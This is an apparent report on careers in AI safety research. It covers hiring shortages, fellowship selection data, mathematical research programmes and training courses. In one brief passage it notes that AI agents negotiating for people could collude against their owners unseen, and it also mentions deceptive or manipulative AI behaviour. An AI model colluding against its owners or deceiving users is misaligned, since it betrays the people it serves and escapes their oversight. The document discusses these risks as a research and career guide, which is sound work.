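Judging by the job board, many people also seem to be training for the wrong work. Nearly half of the 645 posts at AI companies called for information security skills, compared with 37 per cent for research. Żurek knew of very few programmes that train people in AI security.

### Too few organisations

One of the founders of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, concluded instead in 2023, soon after the organisation began, that the field had plenty of talent and needed more employers. In one of its first hiring rounds, Apollo had far more applicants who met a reasonable standard than it could hire. The founder, writing in a personal capacity, thought these applicants alone could have staffed a handful of new organisations, and guessed that the field had between two and 20 times as many suitable people as places for them.

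Starting new organisations could help with the shortage of supervisors. Some fairly junior people would already make decent mentors, especially if they have managed people elsewhere, but they get no practice while they wait for a job at an established organisation. If they start a new one and it fails, they can look for work again with more experience.

But the estimate of 20 depends on mentoring, which Teichman found to be scarce. The lower figure counted only people who could contribute within a month, while the estimate of 20 also included those who would need up to half a year, with decent mentoring. A new organisation adds to the total supply of mentoring only if it brings in experienced people from outside the field or gives people a first chance to supervise. If its senior staff come from another organisation in the field, the juniors they supervised there need new mentors.

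New organisations can also grow too fast. Redwood Research, one of the established groups, tried to expand fairly quickly in its early years and then shrank. The founder who made the estimate admitted to having no solid method for it and to being biased, having just started an organisation. Still, some of the evidence came from applicants, and it is hard to discount the people who could have been useful within a month.

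Much more money is available to founders in 2026, including through Coefficient's Project Tailwind, so the advice to start organisations is easier to follow. Żurek found anecdotes about a shortage of founders but no solid evidence of one.

### Too few people to run things

In April 2026 two field-building organisations, Constellation and Kairos, opened applications for the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for 15 to 30 generalists. Generalists in AI safety include programme managers, operations staff, recruiters, field-builders and others who keep organisations running. The organisers counted around 20 research fellowships and about seven for other kinds of work, which would produce some 300 fellows that year. In their experience, a research post attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research post may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom no more than five are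 qualified.

Because they run a programme for generalists, their estimate of the shortage is not neutral. But Żurek reached a similar conclusion, and it makes sense that one missing manager could hold up several researchers. An organisation with money and good research ideas still can't grow if nobody can organise a hiring round, pay the staff or run the next fellowship. The shortage of supervisors that Teichman describes may be partly the same problem, since a research manager can take over some of a senior researcher's supervision without being an outstanding researcher.

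Organisations can usually hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field. Posts that involve choosing fellows or deciding which projects matter are harder to fill, because employers want both experience and a good understanding of AI safety. The candidates they see tend to be committed juniors or experienced people with little interest in the cause.

This is a change from 2024, when yams and colleagues thought the wider job market had plenty of potential Amplifiers and that organisations often successfully hired people with little background in AI safety for these roles. Perhaps the easy hires have been made, or employers have become fussier. One commenter on Żurek's overview was astounded that people in the field saw almost no experienced field-builders outside their own circles. Environmental, labour and health movements have employed such people for decades, and the commenter suspected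 that AI safety organisations were looking in the wrong places.

The shortage is not universal. In a small set of 2026 interviews with senior staff at AI safety organisations, the leader of a small research group said that hiring for operations was no longer one of the group's main problems, because someone had recommended the right person. The group might well have the same problem again when that person leaves.

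### Choosing the wrong people

Organisations may also fail to recognise applicants who would have done well, and so reject them. MATS has unusually good evidence on this because it can compare fellows' applications with the ratings mentors gave them during the fellowship.

MATS used a timed programming test as one of its selection tools. MATS (2026) found that, in a random pair of one admitted and one rejected applicant, the admitted one had the higher score 70 to 78 per cent of the time. But among those admitted, scores had essentially no correlation with mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. MATS recommended giving the test less weight or dropping it.

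Other information was only slightly more predictive. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that everything measured in the applications together explained 8 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings in one cohort, 34 per cent in the next and 26 per cent in the one after, with fewer than 70 fellows in each calculation. It concludes that reviewers can probably spot the weakest applicants, but that ranking the top fifth is largely guesswork.

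These results make selection look worse than it is. Mentors rated only the people who got in, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. The programming test could have usefully kept out everyone who couldn't program and still show no correlation with mentors' ratings among the people who passed. The ratings are also imperfect. Mentors scored four qualities, including research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but the four scores were so closely correlated that mentors seem to have been giving one overall impression.

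A programme that can't reliably rank its best applicants will reject some who are as good as those it accepts. The largest fellowships receive thousands of applications per cohort, so reviewers also have little time for each one. Żurek suggests that programmes tell applicants they narrowly reject how close they came, and send them straight to the second round of another programme. This would take few resources, but it would not add supervisors.

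### Experienced people who could not get in

A set of 25 interviews in 2026 suggests that experienced professionals do not find it easy to enter AI safety, even if the field is short of senior people. Eighteen were with professionals, averaging 15 years' experience, who were trying to move in from fields including technology, policy, law, consulting and healthcare. The other seven were with leaders and recruiters in AI safety.

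One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The stages included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the leadership and a work trial. The applicant would have expected less for a more senior job in another industry. Another had spent about 15 years in senior digital product roles and found that organisations could not think of any use for those skills. Seven of the 18 no longer felt able to keep trying.

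One employer received 670 applications for a single post. Some hiring managers suspected that applicants had used AI to write CVs that matched the job description too perfectly, and a recruiter met people who could not discuss the experience on their CVs. At another organisation, candidates with impressive operations careers did surprisingly badly in work trials. But one hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 people in a round who looked ready to do the job, so a lack of good applicants can't explain every unfilled post.

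Employers often misjudge experience from outside the field. Several interviewees judged candidates' values partly by whether they had attended the right events, completed the right programmes or used the right vocabulary. A recent graduate who has spent two years in AI safety student groups will do better on that test than someone who has run a hospital department for 20 years.

Employers disagree about how much familiarity with AI safety matters. Some senior staff in the earlier, smaller set of interviews thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about the field in a few weeks, and one organisation had hired someone with no background in it who quickly became very effective. Others doubt that anyone can understand the field's strategic disagreements so quickly. Employers could test this by hiring a few outsiders on short contracts, but several professionals thought employers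 would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person.

The interviews can't show how often experienced applicants fail. Most of the 18 people interviewed came forward after reading an earlier article about the difficulty of entering the field, which would attract people with bad experiences. The interviewers were also trying to make the same career change. Few of the 18 offered what Teichman's employers wanted most. A lawyer with 25 years' experience, for example, is senior but usually can't supervise an interpretability project.

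### A new doctorate and a tenured chair

Mathematicians who have just finished a doctorate face the most competition to enter the field. The usual plan, a fellowship and then a research job, still works for many people but is risky to rely on. MATS made offers to 36 of the 687 summer 2026 applicants who listed theory among their interests, and some of those offers may have been for other kinds of research.

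Selection data show that MATS mentors in interpretability gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills when they ranked applicants, while mentors working on the control and oversight of AI systems cared more about software engineering. The same application can therefore do well with one mentor and badly with another, so a single rejection is weak evidence of someone's ability. Because the process is so noisy, it is reasonable to apply to several programmes, and again the following year.

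A junior mathematician also needs to show an ability to work without much supervision, which a proof doesn't demonstrate. A small experiment with public code and an explanation of why the question mattered and what the result ruled out is evidence of this ability. A reference from an AI safety researcher who watched the work closely strengthens that evidence, and will probably carry more weight than a letter from a thesis adviser. Running experiments quickly is unlikely to be enough by itself for long, since AI systems are taking over that work.

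Professors have better prospects but fewer ways into the field. Senior mathematicians have spent years choosing problems, noticing when a student's project is not making progress and deciding whether a result is interesting. Anthropic advertised its residency in late 2026 to professors in quantitative subjects, among others, and did not require a background in machine learning. It argued that framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing matter more as AI models improve. It offered pay equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year.

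Anthropic also gives each resident a mentor and time for self-study, because good judgement about algebraic geometry doesn't automatically carry over to neural networks. A professor will therefore use some of the field's scarce supervision for the first few months, which is worthwhile if the professor can then supervise others. Professors who prefer training students to doing their own research might consider research management, where that experience is immediately useful and employers struggle to hire.

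## The mathematics that AI safety uses

Much AI safety research needs little mathematics beyond linear algebra, probability and statistics. Four research programmes need much more, and they draw on different fields: algebraic geometry, complexity theory, mathematical logic and cryptography. Tests show only how an AI system behaved in the situations somebody thought to try, and researchers in all four programmes want reasons to expect good behaviour in untested situations.

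### Singular learning theory

Developers usually train a neural network by gradient descent. They compute the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples, and repeatedly make small changes to the weights to lower it. A large network has a vast number of weight settings that fit the examples perfectly but give different outputs on other inputs.

In *Math for AI safety* (2026), the mathematician Lionel Levine describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "go to the coin" and "move right" earned the same score. When the coin was somewhere else, it became clear that the agent had learned to move right. Safety researchers want to predict which of two such rules a network will learn.

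Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, answers a version of this question for Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner gives every setting of the weights a probability instead of choosing one setting. The probabilities before any data arrive are the prior. The learner then raises or lowers them according to how well each setting predicts the data, and the updated probabilities are the posterior. After enough data, most of the posterior lies in some region of settings, which is in effect what the learner has learned.

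The theory gives each region a score, the Bayesian free energy, and regions with lower scores get more of the posterior. Watanabe proved that when there are many examples, the score is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

The symbols mean the following:

- F is the free energy: minus the logarithm of the probability that settings in the region give to the data, averaged over the prior.
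- n is the number of training examples.
- L is the average loss per example at the best setting in the region, where the loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the setting gave to it.
- log is the natural logarithm, and log log n is the logarithm of log n.
- λ, the learning coefficient, and m, the multiplicity, describe how much room there is around the best setting. The volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks like ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m − 1) as ε gets smaller.

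The approximation leaves out a term that stays bounded as n grows. The nL term measures fit, and the other two measure complexity. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so many settings are nearly as good as the best one.

### Two losses compared

Suppose a network has only two weights, a and b, each from −1 to 1, and the prior treats all pairs as equally likely. Two possible losses are a² + b² and a²b², where zero means a perfect fit.

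The loss a² + b² is bowl-shaped and equals zero only when both weights are zero. The weight pairs with a loss of at most ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε. This area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

The loss a²b² is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the pairs with zero loss form a cross. The pairs with loss at most ε fill a thin band around it, with area 4√ε × (1 + ½ log 1/ε). This area shrinks like √ε times a logarithm, so λ = ½ and m = 2.

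With a million examples, settings whose losses differ by less than about a millionth are hard to tell apart, so a millionth is a natural value for ε. At n = 1,000,000, log n is about 13.8 and log log n is about 2.6.

| | a² + b² | a²b² |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect settings | One point | Two crossing lines |
| Area with loss below a millionth | 0.000003 | 0.03 |
| λ log n | 13.8 | 6.9 |
| (m − 1) log log n | 0 | 2.6 |
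| Complexity terms together | 13.8 | 4.3 |

Both losses have two weights and allow a perfect fit, but if one network had a region of each kind, the regions' free energies would differ by about 9.5. A region's share of the posterior is proportional to e^(−F), so the cross would get more than 10,000 times as much as the bowl, up to a constant factor that the formula leaves out. The cross should also have about half the bowl's expected error on new data of the same kind, because that error is about λ/n.

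Bayesian learning therefore favours solutions in which many changes to the weights make no difference to the network's behaviour. Such a solution is simple in the sense of having a small λ, however many weights the network has.

With enough data, accuracy outweighs this preference. If the formula also holds for regions that fit slightly worse, then with 1,000 examples the cross could fit worse by 0.005 per example and still be preferred overall. With a million examples, it could fit worse by only about 0.00001 per example. So a learner might hold a crude, simple solution at first, then switch to an accurate, complicated one as more data arrive.

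Real networks learn by gradient descent, which follows a single path downhill without comparing volumes. Nobody has shown in general that it tends to reach the same solutions as a Bayesian learner, and Levine lists this among the open problems. A simple solution is also not necessarily the intended one, since "move right" could easily be simpler than "go to the coin". At best, developers could use the theory to tell that a network was about to learn the wrong rule, and they would still have to change the training.

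To use the theory, researchers need to find the learning coefficient λ. For small models they can do this by hand, changing coordinates until the loss becomes a simple product. For example, substituting b = at turns a² + b² into a²(1 + t²) and a small area da db into |a| da dt. When the loss behaves like a^(2k) and the area like |a|^h, λ is (h + 1)/(2k), which here is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The loss a²b² is already a product, and each of its two factors gives ½. Because these values are equal, m = 2. Heisuke Hironaka proved in the 1960s that suitable substitutions always exist for losses like these, a result called resolution of singularities.

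Nobody can do this for a network with billions of weights. Instead, researchers estimate λ by adding random noise to gradient descent near a trained solution and measuring how much the loss rises. The loss rises only a little if many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well. As a network trains, the estimated λ jumps at certain points, which researchers interpret as the formation of new internal structure. Most of this work has used fairly small networks, and its validation is preliminary. But according to Levine, related methods have already identified tens of thousands of candidate structures inside a language model with a billion weights.

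### Explaining rare behaviour

Some failures are too rare for testing to find. If a model does something catastrophic on one request in a billion, a million random tests have a 99.9 per cent chance of missing it. A service that handles a billion requests a day would still produce about one catastrophe daily.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, wants to explain a network's behaviour from its internal mechanism well enough to estimate such risks. A full proof about a large network is usually infeasible, so ARC studies "heuristic arguments", which give a reasonable estimate that later information can overturn.

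ARC would like to reason about neural networks by treating the quantities inside them as independent until someone finds a reason why they aren't. An engineer could estimate the risk of a hospital's backup power failing in the same way. Suppose the power fails only if three parts fail on the same day, and each part has a one in 1,000 chance of failing. Without further information, the engineer would multiply the three chances and estimate the risk at one in a billion. If the engineer then discovers that two of the parts always fail together, because the only thing that ever breaks them is a cooling fan they share, the estimate rises to one in a million. Applying this approach to neural networks requires probability theory, and also complexity theory, because an explanation is useful only if a computer can check it in a reasonable time.

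In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tested two groups of methods on small language models. One group searched for inputs likely to trigger a rare output and corrected for the bias this introduced. The other extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Both were better than random testing, but the search methods did best. That is a mixed result for ARC, since extrapolating from internal activity is closer to the kind of explanation it wants.

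*A computational no-coincidence principle* (Eric Neyman, 2025) also states part of ARC's hope as a precise conjecture. It concerns circuits that scramble strings of bits so that each output comes from exactly one input. With strings of 30 bits, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles at random, about one in 1,000 of these inputs, or about 1,000 in total, should give an output that also ends in ten zeros. If none did, it would be an astonishing coincidence unless something in the circuit's structure prevented it. The conjecture is that every circuit for which this never happens has a fairly short explanation that a computer can check quickly, and that almost no random circuit has anything that would pass the same check.

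If the conjecture is true, explanations of this kind exist, but finding them could still be impossibly slow. Mathematicians outside ARC can work on such questions. The nonprofit Resolution says that research on heuristic arguments keeps producing conjectures that specialists in other parts of complexity theory might settle. ARC also submitted questions to a list of open problems for a 2025 conference on alignment theory (Kumar, 2025, *contributing to an open problems list*).

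### Agent foundations

Researchers in agent foundations ask what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals, and when one such system has good reason to trust another. Much of this work began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. The work uses mathematical logic, probability, game theory and a fair amount of philosophy.

One of its best results concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so rational players defect in the ordinary one-round game, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. But computer programs, unlike people, can read each other's source code before they choose.

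One possible program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies can cooperate safely, but the program rejects an opponent that does exactly the same thing and is written in a different programming language. A better program, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Its proofs use the axioms of Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of rules for reasoning about whole numbers.

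When FairBot plays against FairBot, the definition seems circular, because each program's choice depends on a proof about the other's. Löb's theorem, from mathematical logic, resolves the circularity. Let P be any statement that the axioms can express. The theorem is that if the axioms can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", they can also prove P.

Now let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The argument has four steps:

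1. If P has a proof, each FairBot will eventually find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Each will then cooperate, which makes P true.
3. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out in Peano Arithmetic, so the axioms prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove P, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

FairBot is also safe from exploitation. As long as the axioms prove only true statements about programs, it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

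This FairBot may search forever. Andrew Critch published a version in 2019 that looks only at proofs up to a fixed length. In July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof while checking a problem for Levine. Critch corrected the theorem's assumptions, and other researchers have since proved a version of it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Researchers still don't know how long the search must be before two such programs cooperate.

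AI agents are beginning to make deals for people. They could in principle be more open with each other than any two human negotiators, but they could also use that openness to collude against their owners without anyone noticing. Today's agents are neural networks, and nobody knows how to prove much about what a large network will do, even when all its weights are visible. FairBot therefore shows that this kind of cooperation is possible, but not how to build it into current systems.

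Another result concerns inferring an agent's beliefs from its choices. Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments. Treatment A can work only if a patient has a certain gene, and treatment B only if the patient doesn't. Experimenters vary the share of patients with the gene and tell the agent the share each time. If the agent switches from B to A when the share reaches a quarter, it is acting as though A, given to the right patients, works three times as often as B. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that, under certain conditions, repeating this kind of experiment recovers an approximate causal model of everything in the environment that matters to the agent's goal.

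The agent must perform nearly optimally under all the changes the experimenters make, and the experimenters must already know its goal. Without further assumptions, nobody can recover both goals and beliefs from behaviour alone, because many combinations of the two would produce the same behaviour. This is a serious limitation for safety, where the worry is often that an AI system's goals are not what its developers think.

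### Safety by design

The British public research funder ARIA has a programme called Safeguarded AI, which grew out of ideas in a short thesis by the programme's first director, *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023). Dalrymple argues that testing will be too unreliable for powerful systems because they can exploit situations beyond human experience. Even Go programs that beat every human have weaknesses that their games against ordinary opponents did not reveal.

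Dalrymple thinks it may be impossible to prove that a fully general AI system is safe, and proposes proving properties of its solutions instead. For an electricity grid, for example, people and AI systems would first build a mathematical model that experts could inspect. They would then specify what must not happen, such as a blackout lasting more than an hour. An AI system would design a controller and supply a proof that, in the model, the controller keeps the risk below an agreed limit. A small, trusted program would check the proof, so nobody would need to trust the AI system that wrote it.

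As Sahai's fusion plant example showed, such a guarantee is only as good as the model. Engineers already have good models of electricity grids. Dalrymple expects people to eventually build models that also capture the social conditions human flourishing depends on, but nothing similar exists yet. A proof that a chatbot will never manipulate a lonely user would need a mathematical account of manipulation and of the user.

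The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, takes cryptography as its example. Codemakers used to invent a cipher, wait for someone to break it, and patch it. Modern cryptographers began by defining what security means. In one standard definition, an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encrypted copy of one of them, and has to guess which it is. The encryption is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The definition covers any method such an attacker might use, including methods nobody has thought of.

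RESI hopes to find definitions like this for AI safety and mechanisms that satisfy them. It also wants to prove which guarantees are impossible, and which still hold when people combine a safe component with other models, tools and institutions. Its founders include Shafi Goldwasser, who helped create modern cryptography. RESI is so new that it has not yet published its working groups' topics, but Goldwasser's earlier work suggests what such a mechanism might look like.

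In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and to prove each answer. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53 and the proof is the equation 212 − 159 = 53. A checker confirms that 53 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both must also divide their difference, so no number larger than 53 divides both. The checker is a few lines of code and does not depend on how the model works.

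A correct answer to a greatest common divisor problem is perfectly defined. Cryptographers also had an easier start than AI safety researchers, because they could define an attacker's success without referring to human welfare. RESI responds that definitions and mechanisms develop together, and that an impossibility proof can show researchers how to reformulate a problem.

### What carries over to experiments

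Few mathematicians who enter AI safety will spend all their time on theorems. Levine explains how their training helps with practical work by imagining a company that builds an AI tool for proving inequalities. The tool does well on its tests, but the test questions turn out to be the training questions with the letters changed. Its users are disappointed. It proves something weaker than the user wanted, and it fails when two quantities are equal or a denominator is zero, because the training examples rarely included such cases.

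Mathematicians look for these faults out of habit. They check exactly what a statement claims, try extreme cases and search for counterexamples, and someone who designs safety tests has to do the same.

They also tend to ask whether a solution is unique, which matters a lot in interpretability. A network seems to store more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. For example, a network could fit five concepts into a plane by pointing them at the corners of a regular pentagon. If two neighbouring concepts are active at once, reading off one gives 1.31 instead of 1. This error does little harm as long as few concepts are active together.

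Researchers use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to recover such directions from a network's recorded activity. Classical theorems show that no other set of directions would explain the same recordings equally well if the concepts appear in sufficiently varied combinations. But in real networks some concepts regularly appear together, so the theorems don't apply, and the tool may merge two concepts into one.

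Mathematicians most obviously lack programming skills, especially for the routine work of training models, running experiments on them and debugging code. Many are also new to experiments and must learn to include controls and to judge whether a difference could be due to chance.

A less obvious difficulty is working with theorems whose assumptions are false. Resolution proposes proving guarantees about idealised training methods and then bringing real training as close to those methods as possible, even though the assumptions won't strictly hold. It treats its own theories as toys and says that even a formal proof would probably need support from experiments. Mathematicians trained to check that every hypothesis holds may find this uncomfortable.

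Theoretical work also requires philosophical skill. Abram Demski, who supervises MATS fellows studying when people can justifiably trust AI systems, says that a candidate's fit is roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. A strong mathematician with no philosophy might prove theorems without being able to tell which ones are useful. MATS also asks its theory fellows to be comfortable with problems where finding the right formalisation is part of the work. Many doctoral students in mathematics have had little practice at this, because advisers often give them problems that are already precisely stated.

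### The complaint that the problems are too vague or too hard

In several replies to *Mathematicians are feeling the doom*, commenters doubt that outsiders can make progress on theory. One thinks many of the problems are "either ill-defined or too hard to be tractable", and a working mathematician agrees. Agent foundations has relied since its early days on proofs about computer programs, and programs are so varied that most general questions about them are hopeless.

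One of the vague problems is counterlogicals, the question of what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. It arises when an agent considers what would happen if it defected, even though its source code implies that it will cooperate. The imagined situation contradicts itself, so ordinary logic gives no useful answer, and someone has to decide what a sensible answer would look like before there is anything to prove.

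The sceptics' best evidence is the history of MIRI. In the early 2010s, MIRI presented alignment as more of a mathematics problem than a programming problem, and tried to divide it into pieces that mathematicians would enjoy. Another commenter recalls that MIRI later mostly gave up on solving its technical agenda in time. By 2024 it had made policy and public communication its priorities.

Running out of time does not show that the problems have no answers, and some of MIRI's former researchers are still working on them. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announces a group of five who will continue in MIRI's spirit, with projects on concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory. But he thinks that this work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he generally gives higher priority to delaying its arrival.

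The best reply to the charge of vagueness is Levine's survey, which contains eight open problems arranged by mathematical field, several with a small first case. One uses a one-dimensional version of the coin game, in which the coin appears in a random place in a small share of the training episodes. The task is to find how likely the trained network is to move right when the coin is on the left, and the answer is unknown even for a network with only two neurons in its hidden layer. Another problem uses a network that adds numbers modulo 5 with nine hidden neurons. The task is to determine whether all its simplest perfect solutions, in the sense of singular learning theory, use a method that people can read from the weights. A mathematician could start on either problem without experience in AI safety.

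Problems this small may lose their relevance, since an answer for two neurons might not hold for a billion. Levine's larger online collection, Math for AI Safety (MAIS), has more than 100 pages of problems in eight research agendas. It opened in the autumn of 2026, too recently to show whether solving such problems helps make AI systems safer.

The four programmes also differ in how much this complaint applies to them. Researchers can already estimate learning coefficients in real networks, and ARC can compare its estimates of rare behaviour with the true rates in small models. Researchers in agent foundations have fewer ways to find out that their work is going wrong.

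In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Timothy Gowers (2026), another Fields medallist and an adviser to the institute that Jacob Tsimerman is setting up, agrees with Tsimerman that mathematical training suits people for AI safety work. Tsimerman admits that a treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety, at least in the short term. But Gowers defends the work by calculating that if mathematicians reduced the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average.

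The arithmetic is right, but the 0.1 is an assumption, and the sceptics doubt that theory will have even that much effect. Resolution, which is betting more on theory than almost anyone, says it knows of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed. It plans to pursue many at once and hopes that one works.

### The prospect of AI doing the mathematics

Even if the problems are good, AI systems may solve them before a newcomer has finished reading about them. In October 2026 Resolution announced that its agents had formalised Hironaka's theorem by writing out a proof in Lean. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, reports how they did it.

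A single researcher worked with AI agents to write two plans. One was short enough for a person to follow, and the other divided the existing proof into small steps over 112 pages. The researcher then put one agent in charge of the detailed plan, and it started other agents to work out the mathematics informally, write the Lean code and check that the work followed the plan. The job took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 in AI usage and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean.

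Resolution has already used the result to extend parts of singular learning theory, which depends on Hironaka's theorem. The theorem was about 60 years old, so the agents had a published proof to follow, but AI systems also prove new theorems. Much larger formalisations followed within weeks. According to Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, the company has turned a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry into about 16 million lines of code.

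The usual reply is that people still have to choose the definitions and the questions. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and says that current models have less of the judgement this requires than the best human researchers do. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematical Research*, for example, describes two projects, lasting 10 and 35 days, in which a person chose the theorem, fixed the definitions and audited the final statement, while AI agents wrote the code.

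The audit matters because a computer can confirm that a proof is valid without confirming that it proves what someone meant. *Palomar* (Tao, 2026), which introduces a public registry of Lean proofs, lists three things a reader has to check: that the proofs pass the computer's test, that they use no extra axioms, and that the formal statements match the claims in ordinary language. Software can do most of the first two checks, but the third requires someone who understands the subject.

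In an extreme case from December 2026, Bhatt and Kollár (2026) released, in *Resolutions*, 4.5 million lines of Lean that an anonymous person had sent them. The code proves a version of resolution of singularities that algebraic geometers had wanted for decades, for number systems that Hironaka's theorem does not cover. The code took several days to compile. An AI model wrote summaries of some of the results, but Bhatt and Kollár had only glanced at the summaries and would not guarantee their accuracy. Mathematicians had a machine-checked proof that none of them, except perhaps the sender, could yet explain.

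In AI safety, a mistaken definition could be dangerous. A company could validly prove that its model never deceives users and still leave them at risk, if its definition of deception omits misleading silence. Even in ordinary mathematics, bad choices can be hard to undo once others build on them. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but warns that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

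Levine's own collection weakens the claim that people must choose the questions, because AI systems proposed many of them and did the first round of selection. One night in July 2026, while Levine slept, Anthropic's model Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems. He then had GPT-5.6 Sol check whether they were really open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety. The problems that passed became the starting point for MAIS. Levine decided what the survey was for, how to organise it and what to keep after extensive editing.

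People therefore have a smaller role than the usual reply suggests, though still an important one. If one researcher can direct a week of work that would once have occupied a team for years, the role also requires fewer people, or at least different ones. Mathematicians whose main strength is proving other people's conjectures have the most reason to worry. Those who can tell when a definition fails to capture the intended idea will have more and more proofs to check, but Resolution says people now acquire this kind of judgement through long experience and intensive mentorship.

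## BlueDot's courses and the ARENA bootcamp

Mentors have little time for complete beginners, so many people who are new to AI safety start with a course. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge, offers several. Its co-founder Bernardi recalls in *Jamie Bernardi since St John's* that the plan in 2021 was to run courses alongside research, but demand grew so sharply that the courses took over. BlueDot had about 400 participants in 2022 and had taught more than 10,000 people by 2026. By then it had raised $71 million and had 20 employees, with plans to employ 50 within a year.

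Most people begin with BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour course on what advanced AI systems can do, what drives their progress and who controls their development. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. BlueDot also offers a 40-hour governance course. Mathematicians will probably be more interested in its 30-hour course *Technical AI Safety*, which lists mathematics among the suitable backgrounds. All three are free and online.

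BlueDot Impact's technical course takes six days or six weeks. For each of the six units, participants read and write for two to three hours, then join about eight others on a two-hour video call led by someone who knows the field. The published syllabus starts with training safer models, then covers testing them, then interpretability. In the testing unit, participants can read about the methods of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. The reading on how AI thinks takes 35 minutes, so participants should not expect the course to prepare them to do interpretability research.

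Good discussion leaders were hard to find at first, and the shortage held back BlueDot's growth. In 2022 its staff were looking for leaders by sending last-minute messages to people they knew. Two years later BlueDot was testing candidates in a mock discussion, then hiring people half-time or full-time to lead five to ten groups each.

BlueDot rejects more than half of the applicants to AGI Strategy and about three-quarters of those to the governance course. Ang (2026) explains in *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?* that BlueDot looks for people who are already doing something, such as writing, building things or going to events. It has turned down people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word applications. Dozens of applicants in every round give their plan as "apply for fellowships", which BlueDot considers too vague. A mathematician would do better to name a problem,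 explain why it is interesting and say what they have already read about it.

### Projects and career-transition grants

People who finish the technical course can apply for BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*. Participants spend 25 hours on a small project, meet an expert and about eight peers for an hour each week, and publish a write-up. Applicants should be comfortable with programming, but those who aren't can do a written project instead.

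In the January 2026 sprint, Ivan Wiryadi tested probes that other researchers had trained to detect high-stakes conversations from a language model's internal activity. A probe is a simple formula that turns this activity into a score. Wiryadi translated the test conversations into Indonesian, a language absent from the probes' training. Given one high-stakes and one low-stakes conversation, the probes for one model scored the high-stakes one higher about 90.5 per cent of the time before translation and 89.6 per cent in Indonesian. Moving from artificial to realistic conversations reduced their accuracy far more. The result is modest, but an employer can check the code and see that Wiryadi compared the effect of language with a larger source of error.

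BlueDot also funds people who haven't taken its courses. Its rapid grants go up to $20,000 and average about $3,200. Its career-transition grants start at $20,000. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* reports 84 of these, averaging about $63,000. Applicants need recent evidence of ability, a budget and a plan with milestones. Strong work in another field can count as evidence, so a mathematician could submit a good paper with an explanation of its relevance.

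Grant recipients send weekly updates and return any unspent money if they get a full-time job. They cannot hold even a part-time job during the grant, so a professor would have to take leave. BlueDot generally won't pay for a master's degree or doctorate, and it cannot send money to some countries, including China and India.

### What became of BlueDot's students

BlueDot has advertised that 25 per cent of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, looked for the method behind this figure and found no definition of an impactful role and no number of graduates, so readers cannot tell what the figure means.

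There is better evidence for the 342 people accepted onto the alignment course in 2022. Staff judged from the applications that 18 of them were already working on AI safety. In 2024 staff looked up each person online, sent out a survey, and counted 123 who were working on AI safety more or less full-time, an increase of 105. However, 85 of the 105 had written in their applications that they wanted such a career. BlueDot believes that most of the other 20 would not have entered the field without the course.

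The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total. If all 20 entered the field because of it, it cost about £7,500 for each of them. If only five did, it cost about £30,000 each, which is less than most researchers earn in a year.

But BlueDot's own staff judged who would have entered the field without the course. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, some of the 20 might have become interested in AI safety without any course. Bernardi wrote in 2024 that people take a course because the subject already interests them, which makes its effect hard to know. The results also may not apply to current students, since the organisers accepted about three-quarters of applicants in 2022.

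BlueDot now rejects enough people to allow a fairer comparison, between applicants who narrowly missed a place and those who narrowly got one. Thomas-Walters suggests that programmes find out what happened to the first group, because the two groups probably differ little. None of the 17 programmes in the audit, which included BlueDot and ARENA, had published such a comparison.

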